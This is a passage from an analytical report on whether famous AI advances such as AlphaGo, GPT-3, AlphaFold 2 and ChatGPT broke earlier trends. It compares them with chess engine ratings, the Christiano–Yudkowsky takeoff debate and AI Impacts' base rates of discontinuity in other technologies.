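| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 to 900 | 4.5 | 22 | 2.7 |
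| February to August 2026 | 900 to 1,000 | 5.5 | 18 | 1.9 |
| August to September 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 1.5 | 133 | 12.9 |

OpenAI also reported 250 million users in October 2024, 300 million in December and 400 million in February 2025. These figures are too rounded and too close in time to give reliable growth rates, but they show that the rapid growth lasted for months.

The clearest change in ChatGPT's user growth came nearly two years after launch, when the monthly rate doubled from about 7% to 14% in late 2024 and early 2025. This acceleration is more striking because a fixed percentage becomes harder to maintain as the number of users rises. Nobody can say whether the launch itself broke a trend in ChatGPT's users, because there were no earlier users to count.

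Growth slowed to about 2% a month in the first half of 2026, then seemed to jump, but the last row may reflect a change in what OpenAI counted. The News in Data points out that OpenAI described the September figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include people who use its other products. An earlier figure, announced on 31 July, also combined products. It covered ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and a workplace service, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and the announcement did not specify whether it meant weekly or monthly use.

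Averaging growth over a longer period avoids most of this uncertainty. In December 2026 OpenAI still put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Growth from February to December therefore averaged about 3% a month, less than a quarter of the peak rate. By then, more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, about one for every 12 weekly users.

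*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI economists and the Harvard economist David Deming, describes growth on the consumer plans up to July 2025. By then about 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT, and growth was faster in lower-income countries. National Review quotes the paper's claim that this speed of global diffusion "has no precedent" for a new technology. The same passage gives figures of 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 messages per user, so the users were not mainly people who had tried it once and left.

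If TikTok counts as a new technology, the claim that ChatGPT's growth was unprecedented is only narrowly true. According to The News in Data, TikTok had more users than ChatGPT did at the same age for about the first two and a half years after launch. ChatGPT had only just moved ahead by July 2025, when it was two years and eight months old. The comparison slightly favours TikTok because it counts monthly users for TikTok but weekly users for ChatGPT.

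### Surveys of people and firms

Bick, Blandin and Deming used a survey to compare AI with older technologies instead of other apps in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Their study covers generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or other content, so it includes ChatGPT's rivals. They questioned more than 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, according to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). They modelled their survey on the government's main monthly employment survey to get a nationally representative sample.

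People adopted generative AI about twice as fast as the internet. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that nearly 40% of those surveyed had used generative AI 21 months after ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three years, the earliest point with data for computers.

Adoption at work was less unusual. The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that 23% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week and 9% had used it every workday. It concluded that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer did. The later journal version raises overall use in late 2024 to 45% and weekly work use to 27%, and concludes that AI spread faster at work than the computer. Since the revision changed the conclusion, the two technologies must have spread at fairly similar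 rates in their early years at work.

AI has spread quickly partly because people can use it on the computers, smartphones and internet connections they already have. A household that wanted a personal computer in the 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, and one that wanted the internet in the 1990s needed a computer and a paid connection. In 2022, someone who already had a device and a connection could try ChatGPT within a few minutes.

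Despite this objection, the comparison is useful for judging how soon a technology will affect the economy, regardless of whether AI spread quickly because it was useful or because people already had the equipment. But it can't show that people wanted AI more than they had wanted computers. The objection also makes the workplace result less impressive, because most office workers already had computers and AI still spread only about as fast as the computer had, or somewhat faster.

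The measured speed of adoption also depends on the starting date. Bick, Blandin and Deming count from each technology's first mass-market product, although the internet and language models both existed long before that. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020 would more than double the time AI took to reach 40%.

More recent surveys show that use kept rising. Bick, Blandin and Deming's figure for August 2025 was 54.6%. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which collects results from several surveys, puts use at work or at home at 62% in May 2026. Nearly 90% of users said they used AI every week, but only a quarter used it every day. Both Gallup and Bick, Blandin and Deming found use at work rising towards 50% of workers, while a study by Hartley and colleagues found a decline.

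Businesses report much lower use than individuals do, but their use was not growing more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, an increase of about a fifth. The share of individuals rose by about a seventh in the nine months to May 2026. A survey of firms also measures something different, because it gives a small shop the same weight as a large employer and may miss staff who use a chatbot on their own initiative.

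### What was new in November 2022

ChatGPT used existing technology when it launched. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to continue a text, so it might answer a request for a recipe with a list of similar requests. OpenAI had since used instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what the user asks. People first write good answers to sample requests, and the developers fine-tune the model on these answers. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learns to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that the second network gives its answers high scores.

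OpenAI made instruction-tuned models the default for developers in January 2022, after testing them with developers for more than a year. ChatGPT was based on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, improved successors of GPT-3 that developers could also use before the launch. OpenAI trained the model further on conversations so that it could answer follow-up questions, and put it on a free website that required no programming.

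There was no reason for benchmark scores to jump when ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, because developers already had models of about the same ability. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that OpenAI's staff regarded ChatGPT as a more polished version of two-year-old technology, and that the OpenAI scientist Liam Fedus said they had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance. Fedus also recalls in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that it "couldn't even do arithmetic".

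The staff expected little of the launch, which consisted of a blog post and a tweet from Altman. A press account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. If Altman's figure is correct, ChatGPT reached ten times that number in five days. Nick Turley, who managed the project, told the writer Stephen Witt that he had expected to shut ChatGPT down after about a month and use what OpenAI learned to build the real product.

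These people knew the model's abilities better than anyone, but they were surprised because they had underestimated how many people would want to use it. They had some grounds for pessimism because, as Witt recalls, the public had received earlier consumer products based on language models with indifference or hostility. OpenAI's later expectations were too high. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* reports that the company missed its own target date for a billion weekly users by seven months.

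## Chess and speech recognition as comparison cases

The six advances became famous because they looked sudden, so they can't show how AI usually progresses. Chess programs are a useful comparison because people have rated them the same way for decades.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays programs against each other on standard computers at tournament speed and bases its Elo ratings on thousands of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

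*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the leading chess program's 1984 rating as 1,631, and *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) implies that the leader was at about 3,578 by the end of 2021. That is an average gain of about 53 points a year over 37 years. Grace found a fairly smooth gain of 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, so the long-run pace hardly changed, even though chess programs began using neural networks in the later period.

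At 50 points a year, a ten-year break in this series would require a program 550 points stronger than the best of the year before, enough to score about 96% against it. Such a lead is possible in a board game, since AlphaGo's lead over older Go programs was more than twice as large.

### The jump of 2008

The largest step in the chess series came in 2008, and AI Impacts puts it four years ahead of trend. Including the progress expected for that year, the step was worth about five years of progress, or 250 to 300 points if the earlier pace was 50 to 60 points a year.

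The program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead at the same time as the SSDF moved some programs to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. Grace reports that the average program gained 120 points from the new computers, which is almost half of the jump. The SSDF had been using the older model since at least 2005, so several years of hardware progress appeared in the ratings at once.

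*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* calls the 2008 jump an artefact of the SSDF list and says that similar lists don't have it. But in Grace's data, two other lists also show large jumps at about that time, without any change of computer, so part of the jump was real progress in software.

The jump did not start a faster trend. Grace found no further progress on the SSDF list up to the end of 2012. Five years' progress in one year, followed by four years with none, averages out to the old pace.

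### Deep Blue and the world champion

IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). After a heavy upgrade, it won the May 1997 rematch 3½–2½.

Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov, at six games each, were far too short to measure its progress against the trend. The scores imply that it was about 120 Elo points below him in 1996 and 58 above him in 1997. That gain of nearly 180 points in 15 months would put it 2.3 years ahead of a trend of 50 points a year. But if Kasparov had won the last game in 1997 instead of losing it, the implied gain would have been 62 points, almost exactly on trend.

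The match shocked the public because the program's opponent was the world champion. Even a program that improves steadily overtakes the world champion only once, and newspapers report that moment much more widely than the years of progress before it. AI Impacts says the match was also significant because many people thought of chess as a sign of general intelligence. People who followed the ratings had much less reason for surprise. According to Grace, L. Stephen Coles calculated in 1994 that the best programs had gained roughly 40 rating points a year since 1960.

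Deep Blue looks early compared with the SSDF series, which covers ordinary computers. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the first program on that list to pass human level was Shredder 9 in 2005, eight years after the match. Most of that lead probably came from IBM's special hardware, but better software could have achieved the same result. The author slowed down Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, and estimated that it would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer.

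### AlphaZero and Stockfish

Conventional chess programs, including Deep Blue and Stockfish, judge positions with a formula that experts designed by hand. They search millions of positions a second and skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, applied AlphaGo Zero's self-play training to chess and used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate the games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training.

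AlphaZero then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish 8 and drew the other 72, which implies a lead of 100 Elo points. At 50 points a year, that is two years of progress, and Stockfish 8 was 13 months old, so AlphaZero was about 0.9 years early. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) describes a longer match in which an updated version won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, which implies a lead of only 52 points. DeepMind said that the results were virtually identical against the latest development version of Stockfish, so this match also makes AlphaZero about one year early.

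The rating gap may understate AlphaZero's lead, because strong chess programs draw many of their games. AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 games against Stockfish that had a winner, and it also beat Stockfish when given only a tenth as much thinking time. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with few draws, it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo and lost 8, a lead of about 400 rating points.

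AlphaZero's generality was more unusual than its chess rating. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes it as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. The chess series can't measure generality. Even in chess, AlphaZero's lead did not last long. By January 2020, Stockfish 11, which still used a handmade formula, was 150 points stronger by its developers' estimate than the version that had lost to AlphaZero.

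Stockfish adopted a neural network in August 2020. The technique, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), came from shogi. The network learns to evaluate positions by training on millions that a conventional search has already evaluated. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program recalculates only part of the network after each move and can run fast enough on an ordinary processor. Stockfish kept its old search and changed only how it evaluated positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the new version was 93 Elo points stronger than the old one in 60,000 fast test games.

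The ratings in Computer Chess Index (2026), a hobby site, help to isolate this change because every version of Stockfish ran on the same type of processor. The table compares the rating gain from version 11 to version 12, the first release with the network, to the pace of improvement before (November 2016 to January 2020) and after (September 2020 to January 2026).

| Starting time on each player's clock | Earlier pace, points a year | Gain from version 11 to 12 | Years early | Later pace, points a year |
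|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 39 | 168 | 3.7 | 42 |
| 60 seconds | 32 | 105 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 144 seconds | 41 | 90 | 1.6 | 25 |

The network produced a clear jump, which was smaller when the programs had more time to calculate. At the two shorter settings, progress was unusually fast for the next 20 months, at 72 to 83 points a year, then slowed sharply. Over the whole period since the jump, the pace has been about the same as before or lower, so this was a one-off gain followed by a short period of rapid improvement. ImageNet errors, by contrast, kept falling quickly for three years after AlexNet.

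The effect on the SSDF list was modest. The best version of the program Komodo with such a network was rated more than 100 points above the best version without one, about two years' progress at the usual pace. The top rating then stopped rising. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) gives the leader 3,575 points, three fewer than the leader had in January.

### Investment and smooth progress

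In September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether the difference between chess and Go indicated how advanced AI would arrive. Christiano thought AlphaGo had made so much progress because very little effort had gone into Go programs before. He believed large jumps are rare in fields where many people already compete to improve the same product, because they find most of the available gains along the way. He expected important AI systems to come from such fields.

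Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he thought the chess graph looked like. Yudkowsky guessed that it would steepen a little for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for DeepMind's programs. He added that DeepMind had been aiming for generality in chess more than strength, and that he had no firm view of the trend. The ratings fit his guess about the later jump better than his guess about Deep Blue. They show no lasting change around Deep Blue, but a clear step for Stockfish in 2020. Christiano was cautious about that step because the latest SSDF figure he had came from an early version of the neural evaluation.

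Yudkowsky's main reply was that smooth graphs prove little if people can choose which graphs to show. He objected to measuring Go in handicap stones and asked what the chess record would look like in pawn handicaps. He suspected that someone had picked the measure afterwards to make AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano answered that the Go graph was older than AlphaGo, which answers that suspicion. But the choice of scale still mattered. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's strongest Go program was five or six years ahead of trend, then raised his best guess to about ten after recalculating in Elo points.

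They also disagreed about which past technologies AI resembles. Yudkowsky compared it to a single invention, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, that makes something possible for the first time. Christiano replied that such inventions usually matter little until years of work have improved them, and that by then they progress like an industry.

The board games fit Christiano's argument but don't establish it. AlphaZero's lead was 50 to 100 points in chess and about 400 in shogi, where programs had only recently beaten human champions. If shogi programs had received less work than chess programs, as seems likely, the larger jump came in the less developed field. But neural networks may help more where handmade formulas work badly, as they did in Go, and the many draws in chess hide part of any gain. The 2008 jump also counts against a strong version of the argument, because programmers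 had already been working on chess for half a century.

### Hardware and algorithms

Grace's 2013 study covers six areas of computing and finds that improvement was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware. If the two add up, algorithms contributed between a third and a half of the total.

Grace estimates that hardware accounts for about half of the improvement in chess programs, though she calls the evidence very noisy. The share is hard to estimate partly because the benefit of faster hardware changes as programs improve. In the Stockfish 8 experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, halving the number of positions searched per move lowered the program's rating by 14 points at about 17 million positions, but by 335 points at about 8,500. Ratings can therefore rise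 steadily even while the relative contributions of hardware and software change.

Some gains in software also depend on large computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that opening books, endgame tables and learned rules may have taken more computing power to produce than earlier programmers had available. For example, Stockfish 14's developers trained its network on billions of positions, many of them evaluated by another neural-network program, Leela Chess Zero. Comparing engines on equal processors attributes all of the resulting improvement to software.

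Outside games, the division between gains from computing power and gains from algorithms is sometimes unclear. The largest number anyone had factored (split into primes) grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Computing power rose ten-thousandfold in that time, and Grace could not say how much of the progress it explained. For some problems in mathematical optimisation, algorithms alone roughly doubled in speed every year, but people had drawn attention to those problems because progress on them was fast.

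Progress on individual problems could still be sudden. Grace lists times for programs that look for true-or-false values satisfying a long logical formula. On one formula, the programs from 1994, 1996 and 1998 ran for more than 3,000 seconds without finding an answer, but a program from 2001 solved it in 2.9 seconds. In the regular competitions, overall performance improved by only 5 to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem, although gains on particular problems varied widely.

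### Speech recognition

Speech recognition is closer to the image-recognition case than chess is, because deep neural networks spread through both fields in the early 2010s. Researchers usually measure it by word error rate:

> word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If a program transcribes a 100-word recording with six wrong words, three missing and one extra, its error rate is 10%.

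Grace includes speech recognition among several forms of machine learning in which percentage accuracy had improved more and more slowly over recent decades. This is weak evidence of a plateau because, as with ImageNet, the apparent trend depends on the scale used. An error rate that halves at a constant pace also falls by fewer percentage points each time. Grace makes a similar point about machine translation, where another percentage point of accuracy is probably worth more at 90% than at 30%.

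Grace's 2013 study came too early to settle whether deep networks gave speech recognition a one-off jump or a faster trend. Grace also warns that it is easier to measure how well speech recognition works in particular conditions than how many conditions it works in. A program's error rate on one set of recordings could therefore fall abruptly while its usefulness elsewhere improved slowly.

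## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the six advances, with a separate figure for each reasonable version of the past trend.

| Case | Metric | Earlier record | Years early | Pace afterwards | Inputs | What informed people expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Top-5 error | Two contests | 3 to 6, depending on the scale | Roughly 2 to 6 times as fast until 2015 | Same images as rivals; trained on graphics cards | No recorded forecasts; most vision researchers expected little of neural networks |
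| AlphaGo | Elo rating, converted to ranks | 47 years, with poor early data | 3.5 at the 2006–2012 pace; 15.8 at the 2012–2015 pace | Not measured; much stronger programs by 2017 | About 38 times Crazy Stone's CPUs, plus 176 GPUs; 15 to 20 staff | A win in 4 years (Yamashita, 2011) to about 10 (Coulom, 2014) |
| GPT-3 | Loss, perplexity, LAMBADA | Loss formula four months old | About 0 on loss, given its compute; 1 to 2 on perplexity; 1 to 2.5 on LAMBADA | Not measured | 9.5 times T5-11B's compute, close to trend | Loss predictable; no known forecast of its few-shot abilities |
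| AlphaFold 2 | GDT_TS, free modelling | 12 years | 0.9 at the 2016–2018 pace; 3.3 at the 2012–2016 pace; 54 or undefined from the flat decade | Large gains on complexes by 2022, then a plateau | About 128 TPUs for several weeks; no comparable earlier figure | Correct overall shape by 2022, fine detail by the late 2020s |
| Image generators | FID on MS-COCO | About 3 years | 2 to 4 for XMC-GAN; 3 to 4 for Parti; 10 to 15 for GLIDE, on an unreliable baseline | Unchanged for 14 months after XMC-GAN | DALL-E had 3,000 times as many captioned images as XMC-GAN | No known forecasts before 2021 |
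| ChatGPT | Days to 100 million users | Three earlier products | 4 to 6 on UBS's estimate; 0 to 1.5 on the insiders' figure | Faster in late 2024, slow by early 2026 | No jump in the model's ability; a free website | OpenAI staff guessed at most 100,000 users in the first week |

How early an advance appears often depends more on the past trend chosen for comparison than on the case. Against the fastest reasonable baseline, none of the six came more than about four years early. Apart from figures that depend on two nearly equal scores, such as GLIDE's, only those for Go and proteins exceed ten years. In both fields, scores had barely risen for several years at some point before the advance. No figure in the table reaches 100 years, the threshold for a large discontinuity in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*.

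### Newcomers with large budgets

DeepMind came to both Go and protein structure prediction from outside the field, and it put far more engineering into each than the existing teams had. This was easy in Go, where individuals, pairs and small university groups had written most of the programs.

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi contrasts the handful of people who had worked on Go with the dozens of academic groups, and researchers in the low hundreds, working on protein structure prediction. DeepMind did better with about ten people, which he blames on the way the field was organised. Groups kept their methods secret until each contest ended, so they learned from one another only every two years. Hardly any had professional software engineers. Drug companies had an obvious use for the results but had spent almost nothing on better methods.

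So the field had enough researchers that it would not have looked neglected, but it lacked coordinated engineering. Yudkowsky gives a similar explanation in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a debate about how abruptly advanced AI will arrive. He suggests that the pieces of AlphaFold 2 had precedents scattered around AI, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them into something so complicated.

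DeepMind's arrival as a newcomer explains the 2018 result better than the 2020 one. AlQuraishi warned in 2018 that people might be too optimistic, because a company like DeepMind can join a field for the first time only once. But DeepMind's second entry gained 28 points, compared with 19 for its first. In Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, John Moult, one of the contest's organisers, says that AlphaFold 2 scored around 90 on moderately difficult targets, while the best other teams scored about 75. Those teams had had two years to learn from AlphaFold 1.

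The conditions that slow progress on a problem can also give a newcomer an opening. If few people work on the problem, or they rarely share what they learn, scores rise slowly. A better-organised team's result then looks many years ahead of the trend.

DeepMind's choice of problems probably adds to the effect. AlQuraishi notes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the company likes well-defined problems with clear metrics and wants its results to attract attention. Such a company will tend to make its advances in fields with public scores, so those fields may show more jumps than the rest of science.

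The other four advances had no such newcomer. Three people at a university built AlexNet with two consumer graphics cards. OpenAI already had a series of language models when it trained GPT-3, and Google and Microsoft had built models larger than GPT-2. Several big companies were competing in image generation. Developers were already paying to use OpenAI's models when it released ChatGPT.

### General methods in place of hand-built ones

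AlexNet is the clearest case of a general method replacing hand-built parts, because it learned the image features that earlier teams had designed. AlphaFold 2 fits this pattern less well, because researchers were already using deep learning for protein prediction by 2016. Scientific American reports that about half of the teams in 2020 mentioned deep learning in the summaries of their methods. DeepMind went further by training its system end to end, which removed the separate folding procedure.

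AlphaGo combined machine learning with human expertise in Go. Brundage points out that its search used some handmade features and that Go specialists' knowledge shaped its networks and training. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing program for learning Atari video games to Go and got the same result.

A general method does not always speed up later progress. Progress sped up after AlexNet because other teams could make the networks deeper. The chess program Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, but it soon returned to roughly its old pace of improvement. Programmers had already spent decades improving the rest of the program, and its search stayed the same.

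GPT-3 and ChatGPT involved no replacement of this kind. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2, and ChatGPT was a further-trained version of a model already in use. In image generation, developers replaced one type of neural network with another.

### Results that specialists already knew

People who followed Go had seen move-predicting networks in 2014 and the rapid progress of Zen and darkforest in 2015. GPT-2 preceded GPT-3, and the GPT-3.5 models preceded ChatGPT. AlexNet and the image generators also had precursors familiar mainly to specialists.

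Looking back, one can find a precursor for nearly anything, so the existence of one explains little. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which had almost reached a self-sustaining chain reaction an hour before it did. A precursor like this may give no useful warning.

The earlier results helped only some specialists predict when the later one would come. In Go, they helped some people, such as Bowling, who expected superhuman play within five years. They did not help OpenAI's staff, who knew exactly what ChatGPT could do but still badly underestimated how many people would use it.

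AlphaFold 2 seems to have surprised specialists more than anyone else. AlQuraishi found that structure predictors largely agreed that the result was important, while reactions were more mixed in more distant fields. He had expected the progress made between the 2018 and 2020 results to take ten years, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020).

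AlQuraishi argues that experts can estimate how long an engineering problem will take because they know which pieces they need. When nobody knows how to reach a solution, it may take a year or a century. Protein prediction was that kind of problem before 2020, so he could not predict when the missing ideas would arrive, despite his long experience with the contest. GPT-3 was closer to an engineering problem, since OpenAI was enlarging a design that already worked.

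### Whether jumps bought with resources count

A developer can get a sudden improvement by spending much more on a method whose returns people already know. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that this differs from a discontinuity in technology because outsiders can model investment and judge how far it might jump. He counts AlphaGo as an example of such spending. He doubts that GPT-3 was a discontinuity in perplexity, since its cost followed the earlier spending trend.

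Shah also estimates how large such a jump could be. He takes $100 million as the cost of a large AI project at the time, and about $1 trillion as the cost of a secret five-year programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. That is a ten-thousandfold increase, or 13.3 doublings. If the compute in the largest training runs doubles every three and a half months, roughly the pace he assumes, the programme would be this far ahead:

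> 13.3 × 3.5 months ≈ 47 months

Four years is well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it is still a long time in AI. About four years passed between AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol and GPT-3.

Yudkowsky thinks adjustments of this kind are too easy to make after the event. In an online exchange with Christiano, he argues that anyone who already knows the outcome can find some measure on which it continues a straight line. He thinks AlphaGo contained very little that was new relative to earlier AI technology, yet broke the trend in Go. Its parts had precursors, but those precursors would not form a smooth curve of playing strength.

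He makes an exception for advance predictions such as Amodei's. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he counts GPT-3 as some evidence for Amodei's view of AI progress, which he considers close to Christiano's.

One way to test both positions is to ask what an outsider could have calculated beforehand. For GPT-3's loss, the answer is nearly everything. Kaplan and colleagues had published their formula in January 2020. Suppose an outsider had worked out the compute of BERT-Large and T5-11B from published details and extended that growth, 62-fold a year, by the seven months to May 2020:

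> 3.3 × 10²² × 62^(7/12) ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP ≈ 4,200 petaflop/s-days
>
> (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ 4,200)^0.050 ≈ 1.75

The formula predicts a loss of 1.76 for the compute OpenAI used, and GPT-3 came close to the predicted curve. In this case, somebody had drawn the adjusted trend in advance. But the forecast is hard to get wrong, because a tenfold error in compute changes the predicted loss by only about 12%. An outsider using the formula could not have calculated GPT-3's scores on arithmetic or MMLU.

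AlphaGo's strength is much harder to predict from its hardware. The best public guide was Grace's estimate of about 100 Elo points per doubling. At that rate, Crazy Stone would have needed about 12 doublings, or 4,400 times its hardware, to match AlphaGo. Even an outsider who knew about AlphaGo's 38-fold advantage in CPUs would have predicted a lead of only about 520 points.

Other public results would have brought the forecast closer. By January 2016, an experimental version of the Go program Zen that used neural networks had briefly ranked about one level above the older version, a difference of about 230 points. Adding this to the forecast gives 750 points, still two ranks too few.

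Outside forecasters could not have used DeepMind's data on hardware and strength to predict the result of the Fan Hui match, because the company published the data along with the result. The data also support the view that hardware was not enough. *performance trends in ai* (srconstantin, 2017) concludes from them that exponential growth in hardware produced at most linear growth in Elo, so doing better would also take better algorithms. Before the match with Lee, Brundage used the data to project that AlphaGo and Lee would be roughly equal in strength, which was a reasonable forecast. This is evidence against the claim that people adjust trends only afterwards.

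Shah's description therefore fits AlphaGo only if investment includes paying staff. DeepMind paid 15 to 20 people, whose ideas included the value network. No known trend predicts how many good ideas a team of that size will have. If paying people to invent something counts as investment on a known trend, most inventions would qualify and the distinction would be much less useful.

Very large investments are also easier to track. According to computer-go.info, corporations began putting significant resources into Go early in 2016, and probably earlier in private, and by then an individual could hire a thousand processors for two hours. It wasn't hard to keep a few thousand processors inside Google out of view, as it would be with a trillion-dollar programme. Christiano partly concedes this point. He says it matters a lot whether a forecaster knows which problems the AI companies will attempt,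 and that he tries to set such knowledge aside.

Progress may also have looked smoother from inside DeepMind. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the question of how good the company's second-best design was. If DeepMind had discarded a series of steadily improving versions, outsiders saw a jump only because they saw just the last one. They cannot tell whether this happened without dated results for the earlier versions.

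In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano began at 4% and moved to about 8% after looking at past problems. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two. It is also a weak test of extrapolation, since Christiano had said that nobody could extend a trend that far from so little data.

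### How the choice of metric sorts the cases

The advances in language and images look gradual on technical measures but abrupt on measures closer to what people notice. GPT-3's loss followed the trend from smaller models, but its MMLU score was far above theirs. OpenAI reported that DALL-E was no better than DF-GAN on FID, but that people strongly preferred its images. ChatGPT was about as capable as models already available to developers, but its audience grew much faster than OpenAI expected.

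Some of this is arithmetic. As srconstantin points out, linear growth in Elo is equivalent to exponential growth on an absolute scale. Between 2006 and 2012, Go programs gained about 1.5 ranks a year, or 345 Elo points. At that pace, a program's chance of beating an opponent of fixed strength changes like this:

| Time relative to drawing level | One year before | Level | One year after | Two years after |
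|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a game, % | 12 | 50 | 88 | 98 |

The rating rises in a straight line, but within three years the program goes from rarely winning to winning almost every game. Brundage thinks human players occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill, and he saw the same pattern in Atari games, where programs were near human level only around 2014 and 2015. He adds that if DeepMind had started its Go project 10 or 20 years later, better hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman play in one step.

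A system also often has to pass a threshold before it is useful in practice. Yudkowsky notes that AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape and that AlphaFold 1 was not. AlphaFold 1 accounted for 19 of the 47 points (40%) of accuracy gained on free-modelling targets between 2016 and 2020, but it would account for almost none of the rise on a graph of experiments replaced.

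There are exceptions in both directions. AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 made large gains on their fields' main technical scores. People's ability to recognise machine-written news fell gradually as the GPT-3 models got larger, although this measure relies on human judgement. ChatGPT's rise to 100 million users was close to the earlier trend if the insiders' count was right.

A familiar benchmark may also stop measuring what people care about, and a flattening curve on it is then poor evidence that the field has slowed. In the online discussion *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, one participant says that ImageNet scores tracked the general progress of deep networks for only a few years, and that most progress after that happened elsewhere.

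One reply to Shah was that a smooth perplexity curve settles little, because a jump in any strategically important ability, such as reasoning or writing code, would matter. The objection is fair, but counting a jump in any such ability makes jumps much easier to find. If 20 independent abilities each had a 5% chance of appearing to jump by accident, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%. Someone looking for a jump after the event can choose the measure that shows one, which is the same freedom Yudkowsky objects to in people looking for a straight line.

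## How often AI trends break compared with other technologies

Whether six famous advances in ten years is a lot depends on how often trends break in other technologies. AI Impacts looked for breaks in 38 trends from about 21 areas, including bridges, ships, explosives and telecommunications. The table counts the discontinuities AI Impacts found that were equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

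| | All | 100 years or more | Robust | Robust and 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 discontinuities in the last column, because some events broke more than one trend. The ten include nuclear weapons, the superconductor of 1987 and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables. Before 1858, a message could cross the ocean only as fast as a ship. The first cable carried short messages so much faster that it came 2,085 years ahead of the trend. It soon failed, and its replacement in 1866 was another 1,335 years early.

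The telegraph jump was so large partly because a cable is useless until it reaches the far shore, so improvements in telegraphy on land could not affect the transatlantic record before then. Similarly, aeroplanes could not compete with ships until one could fly the whole distance. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, averaged 106 knots, which was about 350 years ahead of the previous trend. Progress was much smoother once cables were established. Between 1956 and 2018, the total capacity of the cables under the Atlantic never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend.

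On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were robust discontinuities of a century or more. AI Impacts treats its figures as loose upper bounds because its researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, searching for famous inventions and offering a bounty for suggestions. Some of the 38 trends also overlap, such as the heights of all structures and the heights of freestanding ones, so one unusual tower can count several times. On the other hand, the researchers may have missed some jumps because they covered only part of the history of some trends.

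The frequency of large discontinuities varied widely by type of metric. Of the 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, 11 had a discontinuity equal to at least a century of progress at the previous rate, compared with none of the six trends in how well a product did its main job. Most AI benchmarks seem closer to the second type, so the overall average may be too high a base rate for them.

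### Comparing AI with the other trends

The study included only two AI trends, ImageNet errors and chess ratings, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. This is weak evidence that AI progress is smoother than progress in other technologies, because 18 of the 38 trends had no such discontinuity, so two picked at random would both lack one about 22% of the time.

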